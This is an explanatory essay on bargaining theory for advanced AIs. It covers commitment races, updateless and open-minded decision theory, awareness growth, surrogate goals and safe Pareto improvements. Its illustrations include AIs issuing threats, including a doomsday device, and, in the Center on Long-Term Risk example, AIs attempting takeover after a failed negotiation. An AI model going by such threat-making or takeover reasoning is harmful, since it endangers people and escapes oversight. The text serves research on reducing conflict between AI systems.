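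A commenter objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her will surely swerve. She would also swerve for a charging animal too stupid to predict what she'll do. But if agents give way to things that can't predict them, people who want something from those agents have a reason to seem unable to predict them too.

Samin replied that an LDT agent's response to a boulder depends on the boulder's origin. The agent swerves for a natural boulder, because doing so won't cause anyone to send more. It does not swerve for a boulder that somebody created, or became, in the hope that agents would swerve. Samin treats rent the same way. A tenant should pay a landlord who would otherwise evict her to get rent from someone else, because the landlord is acting in his own interest and isn't trying to influence her. A landlord who would evict her at a loss merely to make tenants pay is making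 a threat.

This answer makes the agent's policy depend on the history of whatever it faces, which the agent may not know. Alice sees only a car that isn't turning. Giving way is harmless if the driver was born reckless, but it encourages more bullies if he made himself reckless because he expected people to yield. If she can't tell which is true, she has to weigh the two possibilities by her prior, as she did when she chose between daring and swerving.

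The commenter who brought up the boulder also asked whether anyone could state LDT precisely enough to derive Samin's results mathematically. Someone else recalled Yudkowsky describing this as an open problem. The rule is therefore a proposal about how a good agent would behave, and nobody has shown that it follows from any particular decision theory.

### A counterpart that expected a softer agent

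The rule is meant to make unfair demands unprofitable, but this works only on a counterpart that knows about the rule when it makes its demand. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that the optimists have no good reason to assume this. He calls the proposal the Fair Policy, under which an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. The policy solves the problem if the other side chooses its own policy as a best response to it. But the agent using the Fair Policy refuses to adapt to the other side's demands because it fears exploitation. DiGiovanni asks why a counterpart that has concluded many agents will comply with an unconditional demand should not refuse to adapt for the same reason.

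Suppose that Bob must commit to a demand before he learns whom he will meet. He believes that 80% of agents accept any offer and that the other 20% follow Yudkowsky's rule, with 5 as the fair share. If he demands 8 out of 10, he expects just under

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4,

whereas a demand for 5 would get him only 5. He commits to 8 and then meets an agent that follows the rule. It accepts with a probability just under 5/8, so Bob expects just under 5, his counterpart expects about 1.25, and they lose three-eighths of the pie on average. Bob would have done slightly better to ask for 5, but he finds this out too late.

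A harsher rule would not have stopped him. Even if the 20% always refused, demanding 8 would still be worth 6.4 to him. If he thought that only 10% of agents accept anything, the demand would still be worth about 5.3, because everyone else, following the rule, would leave him with almost 5 on average. To deter him in that case, those agents would have to accept less than about 58% of the time instead of 62.5%. Agents following the rule accept as often as they can without rewarding a proposer who knows about it, so the rule does little to discourage a proposer who hopes to meet someone else.

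Samin and DiGiovanni returned to this point in 2026, in the comments on a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent conflict between powerful AIs. The agenda proposes ways for AIs to reduce the harm from a failed bargain without first agreeing on what a fair deal is. Samin commented that he expected smart agents with the right decision theory to solve the problem anyway, and linked to his post. DiGiovanni replied that Samin had shown only that it is irrational for Bob to threaten an agent he knows follows the rule. Bob may have committed earlier, when he could reasonably expect a different policy.

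The optimists can answer that two updateless agents would both have foreseen this. DiGiovanni thinks that updatelessness helps an agent avoid thoughtless commitments, such as those that overlook another fair solution it would have been happy to accept. But if neither agent lets its demand depend on the other's, their demands can still be incompatible, as Alice's and Ben's were.

He raises a different difficulty for a deterministic method that Yudkowsky proposed in 2013. Each agent starts from the outcome it considers fair. If the other side doesn't accept, the agent moves down a list of outcomes that are increasingly unfair to itself and increasingly bad for the other side. For example, it might start at 100 each, then accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Two agents who do this should settle on an outcome short of outright conflict, and neither gains by starting from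 a greedier idea of fairness.

DiGiovanni imagines a well-meaning AI called Friendly offering this procedure to a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without a fight, and doesn't think a fight would be very damaging. It also suspects that Friendly will demand more once the procedure has removed the danger of a serious conflict, so it declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy takes part, but it would then have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

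### Committing without looking

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offered a different reason for optimism. It argued that a race doesn't force agents to commit in a hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes before it simulates the other side and reads the other side's commitment. An intelligent agent would also realise that the other side is equally careful not to look, and so can't be counted on to yield. Both would then choose demands that are likely to be compatible, such as 49% of a pie each.

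The author added a penalty that applies when the demands overlap slightly. If each side commits to taking 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a 2% overlap destroys 6% of the pie. The second part of the penalty addresses the problem that Bob exposed. If the penalty only cut an excessive demand back to 49%, an agent could demand 70% without risk, in case the other side was a "sucker" who had asked for only 30%.

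The scheme depends on both sides guessing well. Under the same formula, two agents that demand 60% each get 20%, and two that demand two-thirds each get nothing. The author expected superintelligent agents to understand each other's biases well enough to avoid such large errors.

He soon became less confident. On 13 April, a day after publishing the post, he gave the solution a 75% chance of working. He worried that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately before it had finished committing. Three days later he described a flaw that might be fatal. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to anyone who became a "rock with an ultimatum" before realising the exception existed. The exception seems harmless, since by definition it doesn't encourage anyone to become a rock. But if agents adopt it, those who commit early and in ignorance will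 win, and the commitment race begins again.

The author still thought that the penalty could prevent a small overlap from becoming a disaster, but that a commenter might have a better account of why commitment races end fairly. On that account, refusing the rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. The decision-maker need not be able to simulate the agent that refuses, because both may rely on some of the same simple patterns of reasoning. The account is close to Samin's view of boulders. But it requires the decision-maker to have anticipated the refusal to some degree, and Bob committed because he anticipated something else.

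### Whether capable agents will agree on fairness

The optimists' policies work well when agents have similar ideas of a fair split and expect this of one another. In Yudkowsky's story, the children refuse fewer offers as they keep playing, because they learn from one another what is fair. Samin doesn't expect this to happen between strangers with different values. He says an adult bargaining with aliens probably shouldn't revise their idea of fairness after a refusal, and certainly not towards anything asymmetric. The reason is presumably that aliens could exploit this by refusing more often. Refusals waste little when two parties split $10 and roughly agree on what is fair. But the commenter who had raised the question worried that in real bargains, which involve many issues at once, the losses could be almost as bad as if nobody ever gave in.

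Agreement would therefore have to come from how the agents reason before they meet. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that it will. An AI may face high-stakes bargains long before it is as capable as it could become. Two AIs that accept the same decision theory may still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. No way of bargaining is best against everyone, so an AI that learned among agents who give in easily may clash with one that learned among stubborn agents, even if both learned well.

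Soto disputes the general assumption that more intelligence makes the problem easier. Beating a copy of itself at Go becomes harder as an AI becomes smarter, while turning the solar system into computers does not. He thinks reliable cooperation is more like the Go task, because smarter agents get better at coordinating but also at taking a little more for themselves.

One critic described to Yudkowsky how an agent might turn the fairness rule against its user. The agent punishes its counterpart in proportion to how far the counterpart's view of fairness is from its own. A counterpart that adapts to incentives would then adopt the agent's view, just as the original rule is supposed to make others adopt the user's. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents won't bargain in a way that rewards being one step more sophisticated than the other side. He said they will refuse unfair offers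 from an opponent that tries this, however sophisticated it is.

The critic answered that this is itself a standard of fairness, applied to bargaining methods instead of shares, and saw no reason why most superintelligences should hold it. A young AI might believe that most others are simulating it and adapting to what they find, and would then want to be stubborn. An agent that refuses also loses whatever its opponent had offered.

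DiGiovanni shares some of the optimists' expectations. He thinks that fair demands will be more common than aggressive ones, because more agents will accept them, and that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical deals. He also expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. But he disagrees that their intelligence guarantees this, since an AI with unusual values or an unusual prior may still consider the risk of a fight worth taking.

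## Revising only when new possibilities come to light

An updateless agent can only account for possibilities it has thought of. Alice could weigh the risk of a crazy driver because she knew that some drivers are crazy. If that had never occurred to her, she would have assigned such drivers zero probability in her prior, and always daring would have seemed risk-free.

Macé and colleagues propose a middle position for such cases, which they call open-minded updatelessness. The agent keeps to its policy when it learns which of the possibilities it had considered is true. If it thinks of a possibility that its prior left out, such as its bargaining partner's view of fairness, it works out what prior it should have had at the start and follows the best policy under that prior.

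### Learning a fact and conceiving of a possibility

Bayesian updating moves probability among possibilities the agent already has in mind. A card player who sees an ace in her opponent's hand rules out the hands without it. If she discovers halfway through the game that the rules let him swap hands with her, she has to consider a possibility she had given no probability. Updating cannot handle this kind of change, called awareness growth. If she was certain that either X or Y was true, she stays certain of that after updating, and so gives no probability to a third possibility, Z.

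If Alice has heard only of normal counterparts and plans always to dare, she is sure that any counterpart will foresee this and swerve. Her prior therefore assigns zero probability to seeing her counterpart dare. If he does dare, she can't use Bayes' rule to update, because she would have to divide by zero.

A closed-minded updateless agent acts as if the new possibility had never occurred to it. It stays consistent with its original plan, but the plan may be impossible to follow, for instance if a newly discovered rule forbids the next move. Macé and colleagues suggest that the agent could then take the closest permitted policy, or be open-minded only in such cases. Their main objection to closed-mindedness is that a prior with an important gap can produce a terrible policy, which the agent keeps even after noticing the gap.

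A careful agent might set aside some probability for whatever it has failed to think of. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that her beliefs may be incomplete but can't say what is missing. If she could, she would give the missing possibility some probability. Setting aside probability for the unknown might make Alice more cautious about committing, but she would still have to decide what to do once she could name the possibility.

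### An Alice who had never thought of crazy drivers

This Alice initially values always daring at 0 and giving way at −1, so she commits to daring. Her counterpart dares anyway. While looking for an explanation, Alice realises for the first time that some drivers might dare whatever her policy is.

If she is open-minded, she now asks how likely she should have thought such drivers before the game. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability, though they call the example unrealistic. Crazy and normal drivers then get 1/2 each, and always daring is worth

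½ × 0 + ½ × (−10) = −5.

Giving way is worth −1, so she swerves. She might instead consider how a driver could come to be crazy, for example what kind of evolution would produce a taste for crashing, and conclude that the probability should have been below 1/10. Always daring would then still be the better policy, so she would dare.

| Alice's way of deciding | Rebuilt prior of 1/2 | Rebuilt prior of 1/20 |
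|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded updateless | dares | dares |
| Open-minded updateless | swerves | dares |
| Updateful | swerves | swerves |

With a rebuilt prior of 1/20, the open-minded Alice crashes into a driver she knows to be crazy, just as she would have if she had known about crazy drivers all along. She uses the dare to notice that her prior left out crazy drivers, but not to update on which kind of driver she faces.

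An open-minded version of the AI that held out for 60% of the joint profits would reason the same way. Suppose it had never occurred to the AI that a company's founders might legally bar its negotiators from accepting less than half, and it now learns that the other side has such a rule. Since a collapse would ruin its own company, holding out made sense only if fewer than about 2% of counterparts were immovable. If the AI thinks it should have expected such a rule in 5% of companies, it accepts half. But if it had known about these rules from the start, and had correctly estimated that 1% of counterparts were immovable for any reason, it would hold out and its company would fail.

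The agent's revised policy must also fit what it has already done. A negotiator who has issued a threat can decide not to carry it out, but can no longer adopt a policy of never making threats. The revision also depends heavily on which new possibility the agent thinks of. Macé and colleagues mention that Alice might conclude that her senses had deceived her and her counterpart had really swerved, in which case she has no reason to give way.

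### Exploiting an open mind

A normal counterpart predicts Alice's entire policy, including what she would do if she became aware of crazy drivers. If he foresees that she would give them a probability of 1/2 and swerve, he dares in order to make her think of crazy drivers. She loses 1 by giving way to a driver who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by expanding the agent's awareness, and the policy the agent then adopts does worse against that adversary than its old one. They define two versions of open-mindedness. In the ex ante optimal version, the agent always switches to the policy that is best under its rebuilt prior. In the unexploitable version, the agent does the same unless switching would make it exploitable, in which case it may use only policies that were acceptable before its awareness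 grew.

Once her counterpart has dared, Alice can either swerve or dare back. With a rebuilt prior of 1/2, swerving is ex ante optimal, but it encourages normal drivers to exploit her. Daring back prevents this, but she now values that policy at −5, so neither policy is both ex ante optimal and safe from exploitation. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can reveal something that changes which policy looks best, and the change hurts the agent against that adversary but helps it on average across everyone it might have met.

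The conflict is milder if Alice can randomise. If her counterpart's payoffs mirror hers, daring back 11% of the time is enough to deter a normal driver. Under her rebuilt prior, this policy has an expected payoff of −0.995, slightly better than giving way, and it leaves normal drivers nothing to exploit. But if her rebuilt prior probability of meeting a crazy driver were 0.6, the expected payoff would be about −1.19, and she would again have to choose between the two demands.

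Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version. If Alice accepts the rebuilt prior but keeps daring, she is following a policy that she considers much worse than the alternative. In practice, a crazy driver will make her aware of crazy drivers and then crash into her. In the discussion of their essay, they added that if Alice had known about crazy drivers from the start and had given them the same probability, she would also have chosen to swerve. Normal drivers would have taken advantage of her then too, so open-mindedness leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have.

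One critic replied that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, and that a crazy driver looks exactly like a normal one who managed to commit first. Alice's rebuilt prior therefore has to include the possibility that the other driver committed before she did, and she may well put the probability of that above 1/10.

Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded: open-mindedness may take more computation, it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse, or others may respond differently to it. For example, a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An AI that expects to meet exploiters could therefore be under pressure to stop reconsidering early, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

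### Racing to shape one another's awareness

Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness doesn't end commitment races. If an agent behaves in a crazy way that others never expected, the others will add that behaviour to their priors, possibly with a large probability. If their best policy is then to give in, the agent benefits from having behaved that way. Agents would therefore race to make commitments that surprise one another. He asked how this differs from ordinary exploitation, where somebody learns that an agent gives in to threats and so threatens it. That victim, too, would have wanted to give in if it had known from the start the threat was coming.

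The authors replied that an open-minded Alice asks what she would have done had she known that her counterpart might be crazy, not what she would have done had she been sure he would dare. If she thinks he is unlikely enough to be crazy, she stands firm. They also argued that open-mindedness removes a reason to avoid thinking. An AI might refuse to consider new possibilities for fear of weakening its commitments, but an open-minded AI wants its policy to be the one a fully aware version of itself would have chosen. Other agents then have an incentive to tell it only things it would have wanted to know in advance.

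This last reply works only if the agent gives new possibilities sensible probabilities. Under the principle of indifference, one surprising dare raises Alice's prior for crazy drivers from 0 to 1/2. But if she had already divided normal drivers into ten kinds, the same principle would have given crazy ones 1/11, just below the threshold, and the dare would not have changed her decision. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that a rebuilt prior is harder to influence than an agent's current beliefs, since behaviour that the prior already covers doesn't change it. He wanted to see how much of the problem this solves, and didn't expect it to solve all of it.

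A trusted mediator could reduce the advantage of surprise. In *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025), participants report their preferences to a mediator, who pools everything they are aware of and shares it with the whole group. They can then report again, because someone may have pretended to know less than she did. Two bargainers who did this before committing would find it harder to surprise each other later. But bargainers in a commitment race gain by committing first, so the mediator would have to reach both sides before either commits.

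### What probability to give a new possibility

The most popular answer in the literature on awareness is reverse Bayesianism, a rule that the economists Karni and Vierø proposed. When an agent conceives of a new possibility, the rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones the same. Suppose Alice thought that 60% of drivers were timid and 40% normal, and then learns that drivers can also be crazy. If she gives crazy drivers 10%, the others fall to 54% and 36%. If she gives them 50%, the others fall to 30% and 20%. Reverse Bayesianism permits both, so it doesn't settle the probability of crazy drivers, which determines whether she swerves.

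Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rationality does not always require even the ratios to stay fixed, because becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. For example, Alice might think of crazy drivers because she realises that her town's drivers grew up racing for money. She would then have reason to add crazy drivers to the possibilities she considers, and also to think that timid drivers are rarer, relative to normal ones, than she had thought.

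Philosophers have since looked for a better account. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates the change in what an agent can conceive of from the assignment of probabilities to the new possibilities, and argues that we need a theory of the change before any rule for assigning the probabilities. Pettigrew finds that the various arguments for Bayesian updating, which agree about how to respond to new evidence, support different norms for awareness growth. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with even slight doubts about its prior may replace it when it becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent holds several candidate priors, adjusts each by reverse Bayesianism, and then uses whichever it now trusts most, so the ratios between its probabilities can change even though it applied the rule to every candidate.

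Many philosophers believe that orthodox Bayesianism cannot handle awareness growth. They argue that it would need catch-all propositions, such as "something I haven't thought of", which they consider defective. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) rejects this argument and holds that the orthodox theory is particularly well suited to awareness growth. If Alice can use a catch-all, it would protect her from exploitation. Suppose she had given "some other kind of driver" 5%. When she later thought of crazy drivers, she could give them at most 5%, so no surprising dare could persuade her to give way. But if crazy drivers are common, the same limit would make her keep crashing into them.

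### Demski's defence

Abram Demski argues for more openness than awareness growth alone would allow. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega comes back every week. Omega tossed the coin only once, and it landed against the agent, so Omega asks for $100 each week, for ever. Had it landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week that it predicted the agent would have paid. By the agent's prior, paying is worth

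½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

a week. An updateless agent therefore keeps paying. By the hundredth week it has handed over $10,000 for the sake of a world that it has known since the first week not to be real.

Demski expects many readers to think the agent is foolish by then, but some commenters were happy to keep paying. One compared the case to an ordinary counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already agree with him, and came to prefer another, Lizard World. In it, an agent on Earth starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it will end up in a world of lizards who richly reward updateful behaviour. Because it never updates, it keeps trying to please the lizards long after it is sure that it lives on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior includes many strange worlds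 like this one. A bargaining AI might refuse every compromise because its prior includes an imaginary world that rewards stubbornness.

A commenter pointed out that other imaginary worlds would punish the same behaviour, so their effects might cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem but doubted that all of the effects would cancel.

As one remedy, Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent judges its policies by beliefs it held at some earlier date, and this date keeps moving forward without limit. In week 100, for example, it might use its beliefs from week 10. It therefore stops paying Omega once the date passes the week in which it learned how the coin had landed. Demski does not fully endorse the condition, which he uses mainly to show how an updateless agent can fail to learn. The condition would also let a bargainer's opponent win by keeping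 up the pressure until the agent's prior reflects the facts.

Eventual Learning goes well beyond what Macé and colleagues proposed. The agent always knew that the coin could land either way, so it hasn't become aware of anything new. Demski justifies the revision by arguing that an agent may not know which prior is correct. He imagines people building an AI who have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe by the standards of the other. They would want the AI to find out which is right and use it, rather than compromise between them forever. He thinks any agent that is still working out its prior should do the same. One of the original authors noted that their proposal also allows an agent to revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors.

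One objection is that an agent that updates at all has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops updating. Demski anticipated this and replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that updateless agents would keep their own decision procedure either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about when several versions of updateless decision theory would preserve themselves.

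Another critic argued that an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe, since somebody might punish it even for learning which prior it endorses. Demski answered that an agent could pay Omega some of the time. Suppose it has $500, Omega will come five times, and it wants to maximise the product of its final wealth in the two worlds. It should pay twice, which leaves it with $300 in the world where it pays and $20,500 in the other. The critic replied that the agent still has to choose between learning and standing firm each time Omega comes.

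### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski (2025) made this idea concrete in *Geometric UDT*, which treats the hypotheses in the agent's prior as if they were parties to a negotiation. If they cannot agree, the agent does what an updateful agent would do. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

His example is an AI that will soon learn whether people value puppies or rainbows, which it initially considers equally likely. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Either way, people care equally about the real world and the one that might have been. By the AI's prior, making whatever people turn out to want has an expected value of 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 100. An updateless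 AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Demski's proposal prevents this by requiring that the puppy hypothesis do at least as well as it would under an updateful AI.

In Chicken, the same guarantee can stop Alice from ever being firm. An updateful Alice gets −1 against either kind of driver. Always daring gains her 1 if this driver is normal but loses her 9 if he is crazy. If "this driver is crazy" is a separate hypothesis, and a deal offers no other gains under it, the guarantee rules out daring even if the hypothesis has a probability of one in a million. But if a single hypothesis states that one driver in 20 is crazy, always daring is worth −0.5 under that hypothesis, which is better than −1, so Alice can dare. Whether the proposal lets her dare therefore depends on how she divides her prior into hypotheses.

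Demski also acknowledges that an agent with a broad enough set of hypotheses may find no improvement on the fallback. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, no policy can be an improvement under both.

### Relabelling evidence as awareness

An agent that wants to escape a commitment that has turned out badly could claim that whatever it has just learned is a new possibility. Suppose Alice's prior did give crazy drivers a 5% probability, and she now sees one dare. She had never imagined a crazy driver in a red van who had promised his brother that he wouldn't swerve. If this counts as awareness growth, she can rebuild her prior after almost any observation, which makes her updateful in practice.

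*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) treats such a discovery as two changes, in which the agent becomes aware of a proposition and then learns that it is true. Ordinary updating handles the learning. An open-minded agent should let only the change in awareness affect its policy. The driver in the red van is one kind of crazy driver, so he falls within the 5% that Alice had already set aside for crazy drivers. Thinking of him doesn't make crazy drivers as a whole more likely, so she still dares.

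This safeguard is weaker when the possibility really is new, because there is no earlier probability to limit the one Alice assigns now. Suppose she has just seen a driver dare, and she would much rather swerve. She may tell herself that she should always have thought crazy drivers were common, when she thinks so only because she is looking at one. She could check this by asking what probability she would have given them if she had read about them before playing any game. If the answer is 3%, she should not use 50% now.

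Macé and colleagues favour a stronger protection, in which the agent uses principles to set a prior over any set of possibilities each time its awareness grows. If Alice had settled her principles before the game, she would have less freedom to choose a convenient probability. But they also allow the principles to change as the agent reflects, and an agent under pressure may find reasons to reflect. Demski's definition in LessWrong's entry on open-minded updatelessness, which he last edited in May 2026, is looser. It covers theories that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence, and does not require the agent to have become aware of anything new.

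## Keeping the demand while reducing the cost of failed bargaining

An agent that has made a tough demand can keep it and still avoid ruin by changing what happens if the other side refuses. Some researchers hope that AIs will arrange such changes beforehand, so that a failed bargain harms both sides less while each still asks for what it would have asked anyway.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, describes how two AIs may, like Alice and Ben, each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. The research it proposes is meant to reduce the harm from such failures.

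### Improvements that work however the agents bargain

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, asked whether people who bargain through representatives could secure one without knowing how the representatives would bargain. They called a change to how the representatives bargain a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if it leaves every party at least as well off, whatever the representatives' original strategies were.

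Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is not safe in this sense. It gives Alice −0.5 on average, which is better than a crash but worse than the 0 she gets if Ben swerves. If each driver expects the other to swerve, both will reject the coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a driver may also pretend to expect this, because the claim strengthens their position.

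An SPI avoids these difficulties by replacing each possible outcome separately. If the drivers would have crashed, they get something better than a crash, and if Ben would have swerved, he still swerves. The drivers don't have to reveal what they expected or agree on what is fair. The two AIs that went to war over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions could each keep their own definition of fairness and agree only on a substitute for the war.

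### Two programs that each demand 60

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents that bargain by submitting computer programs that can read each other's code. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power. A rule that neither can change guarantees each at least 40 in any deal, so the possible deals run from 60/40 to 40/60. Both demand 60, and a conflict would leave both with nothing.

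Each AI can add a renegotiation clause to its program. The program first checks whether the other program has such a clause, and if not, it follows its ordinary strategy of demanding 60. If both have the clause, the program works out the result of both ordinary strategies. If that result is conflict, it looks for another outcome that both clauses allow. If there is none, the conflict goes ahead.

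If each clause named a single replacement, A might name 60/40 and B 40/60, and their demands would conflict again. Each clause therefore specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program accepts. A's set includes every outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A between 40 and 60. B's set is the same with the roles reversed. The two sets overlap where each gets 40, so the AIs settle there and leave 20 units unused.

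DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this guarantee. Under certain assumptions about its beliefs, each AI does at least as well by adding a clause of this kind to whatever program it would otherwise have used. If both add one, each gets at least as much as it would in the efficient deal that is worst for it. A deal is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Here that minimum is 40, which each would have got by conceding fully.

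An even split would waste nothing, but if the clause allowed it, B would get 50 by refusing to concede and only 40 by conceding. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee cannot in general be higher. An AI that expects its counterpart to accept almost any replacement may propose only the one that is best for itself.

Without the rule about minimum shares, A and B could divide the 100 units in any way, so full concession would leave an AI with 0, the same as conflict, and the guarantee would be worthless. The guarantee is useful when conflict is worse than surrender. *Update for readers*, a note published with a plain summary of the proof, accompanies an example in which two nations divide a territory worth 100, where any split is possible and each would lose 50 in a war. The guarantee rules out the war but may leave both nations with 0.

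The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more extreme case, in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation clauses, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to take over without a doomsday device, which is still a bad outcome but a better one for both.

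### Why an updateless agent could accept the clause

Suppose Alice's policy is always to dare, with a clause that makes her swerve at the last moment if the other driver has also dared and has the same clause. Suppose also that when both drivers swerve, each is as humiliated as if they had yielded alone, and so loses 1. If Alice meets Ben and he has the same policy, each loses 1 instead of 10.

At *p* = 0.05, if every driver who dares regardless has the clause, Alice's policy is worth

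0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05.

If half of them have it, the policy is worth −0.275, and if none do, it is still worth −0.5. Alice therefore expects to gain under her prior, provided that normal drivers keep swerving. Normal drivers lose 1 whether they swerve or dare and rely on the clause, so they gain nothing by daring. Alice can break the tie in favor of swerving by attaching a small fine to the fallback.

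A more generous clause would remove her advantage. If the fallback were a fair coin toss, a normal driver would lose only 0.5 on average by daring, so he would dare. Alice's policy would then be worth −0.5, no more than daring without any clause.

An updateless Alice can adopt the clause without giving up her demand or her power to deter. The clause is also better for her once she has seen Ben dare, because she loses 1 instead of 10. People can therefore recommend it whether or not they think she should act on her prior.

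The clause gives a stubborn counterpart no more than it could have had by conceding, whereas an exception that withdraws her demand whenever somebody makes an incompatible one could give it more.

### Simulated wars and surrogate goals

In a simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two parties who hold a lottery for a territory instead of fighting over it. If A would have won the war 70% of the time, A gets the territory with 70% probability, and both avoid the destruction. The parties still need compatible ideas of what to simulate. A might accept only a lottery that reflects its chance of winning, while B insists on even odds. The Center compares the idea to single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies.

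Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) proposes that an agent add a meaningless "surrogate" goal to those it already has, in the hope that anyone who threatens it will target that goal instead. In the earlier example, a researcher threatens to release a virus unless an AI pays him $100 million. The AI could build a successor that hates the deletion of a particular worthless file as much as it hates the virus. The researcher can then threaten to delete the file instead. If the successor refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, nobody suffers the $150 million loss that the virus would have caused, so even an AI that never pays would benefit from the surrogate goal.

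The successor should treat the two threats alike only if carrying out the new one would cost the researcher almost as much as carrying out the old one. Releasing the virus would have cost him $150 million too. If deleting the file costs him nothing, he can make threats far more freely, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that the target's bargaining position gets worse when the surrogate is more attractive to attack than the original goal. Matching the two threats is hard when neither side knows exactly how attractive each one is to the other. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, lists such private information among the main obstacles.

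### When a cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

An SPI leaves both parties better off than the same strategies would without it. But an AI that knows a failed bargain will do little harm may choose a different strategy.

Suppose A can either demand 60 or be accommodating. An accommodating AI accepts 40 if the other demands 60, and splits evenly if the other is also accommodating. Let *q* be the probability that B is accommodating.

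| A's choice | No fallback | Fallback of 40 each |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 60 | 60*q* | 40 + 20*q* |
| Be accommodating | 40 + 10*q* | 40 + 10*q* |

With no fallback, A should demand 60 only if *q* is above 0.8. With the fallback, demanding 60 is better whenever there is any chance that B is accommodating. Suppose each AI puts *q* at 0.7. Without the fallback, both would be accommodating and get 50. Expecting the fallback leads both to demand 60, so each gets 40 even though the clause works as designed.

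The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to join an SPI only if joining does not encourage higher demands, and offers two ways to make that condition precise.

Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. An AI violates this if it reads the program of its counterpart, B, finds a renegotiation clause and raises its demand from 50 to 60 in response. When the condition holds, taking part does not weaken B's bargaining position.

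Foreknowledge independence is stricter. It requires the agent to make the same demands it would have made had it known, before choosing them, that its counterpart would not take part. In the Center's example, an AI demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50% had it known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. It therefore satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. If it then meets a counterpart that demands 50% and has no clause, their demands add up to 110% and they fight, although an AI that did not know about SPIs would have made a deal.

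The Center has not settled whether agents need the stricter condition, but the calculation above is a reason for updateless agents to take it seriously. An updateless agent chooses its demand and its clause together, using its prior over how many counterparts have clauses. If that prior makes many clauses likely, the agent will favour higher demands. It could avoid this by choosing its demand as though no fallback existed and adding the clause afterwards, but it would have to convince others that it had done so.

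### What the guarantee assumes

DiGiovanni wrote in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that SPIs came closer than anything else he knew to dissolving bargaining problems, but were "not a slam dunk". The later proof depends on several assumptions that he and his colleagues still want to relax.

One is that nobody will punish an AI for adding the clause. The original argument was that punishment would be pointless, because the outcomes that A adds give B nothing at A's expense. *Update for readers* now calls this argument "pretty questionable" and credits the objection to Lukas Finnveden. B might have accepted an even split in renegotiation for fear of getting nothing. If A's clause guarantees B at least 40, B can hold out for 60 and risk only 10 instead of 50. A might fix this by offering the 40 only if B does not become more demanding in response.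 *Update for readers* describes this fix as promising, but without much confidence that it works.

An AI that knows only that its counterpart uses SPIs might also take this as a sign of weakness, decline to use them itself and demand more. Participation independence doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only AIs that use SPIs.

The proof also assumes that the agents commit independently of one another, so it doesn't cover commitment races, the situation that worries Kokotajlo. The Center says that unpublished work suggests the central argument holds without this assumption, but the Center still has to check this.

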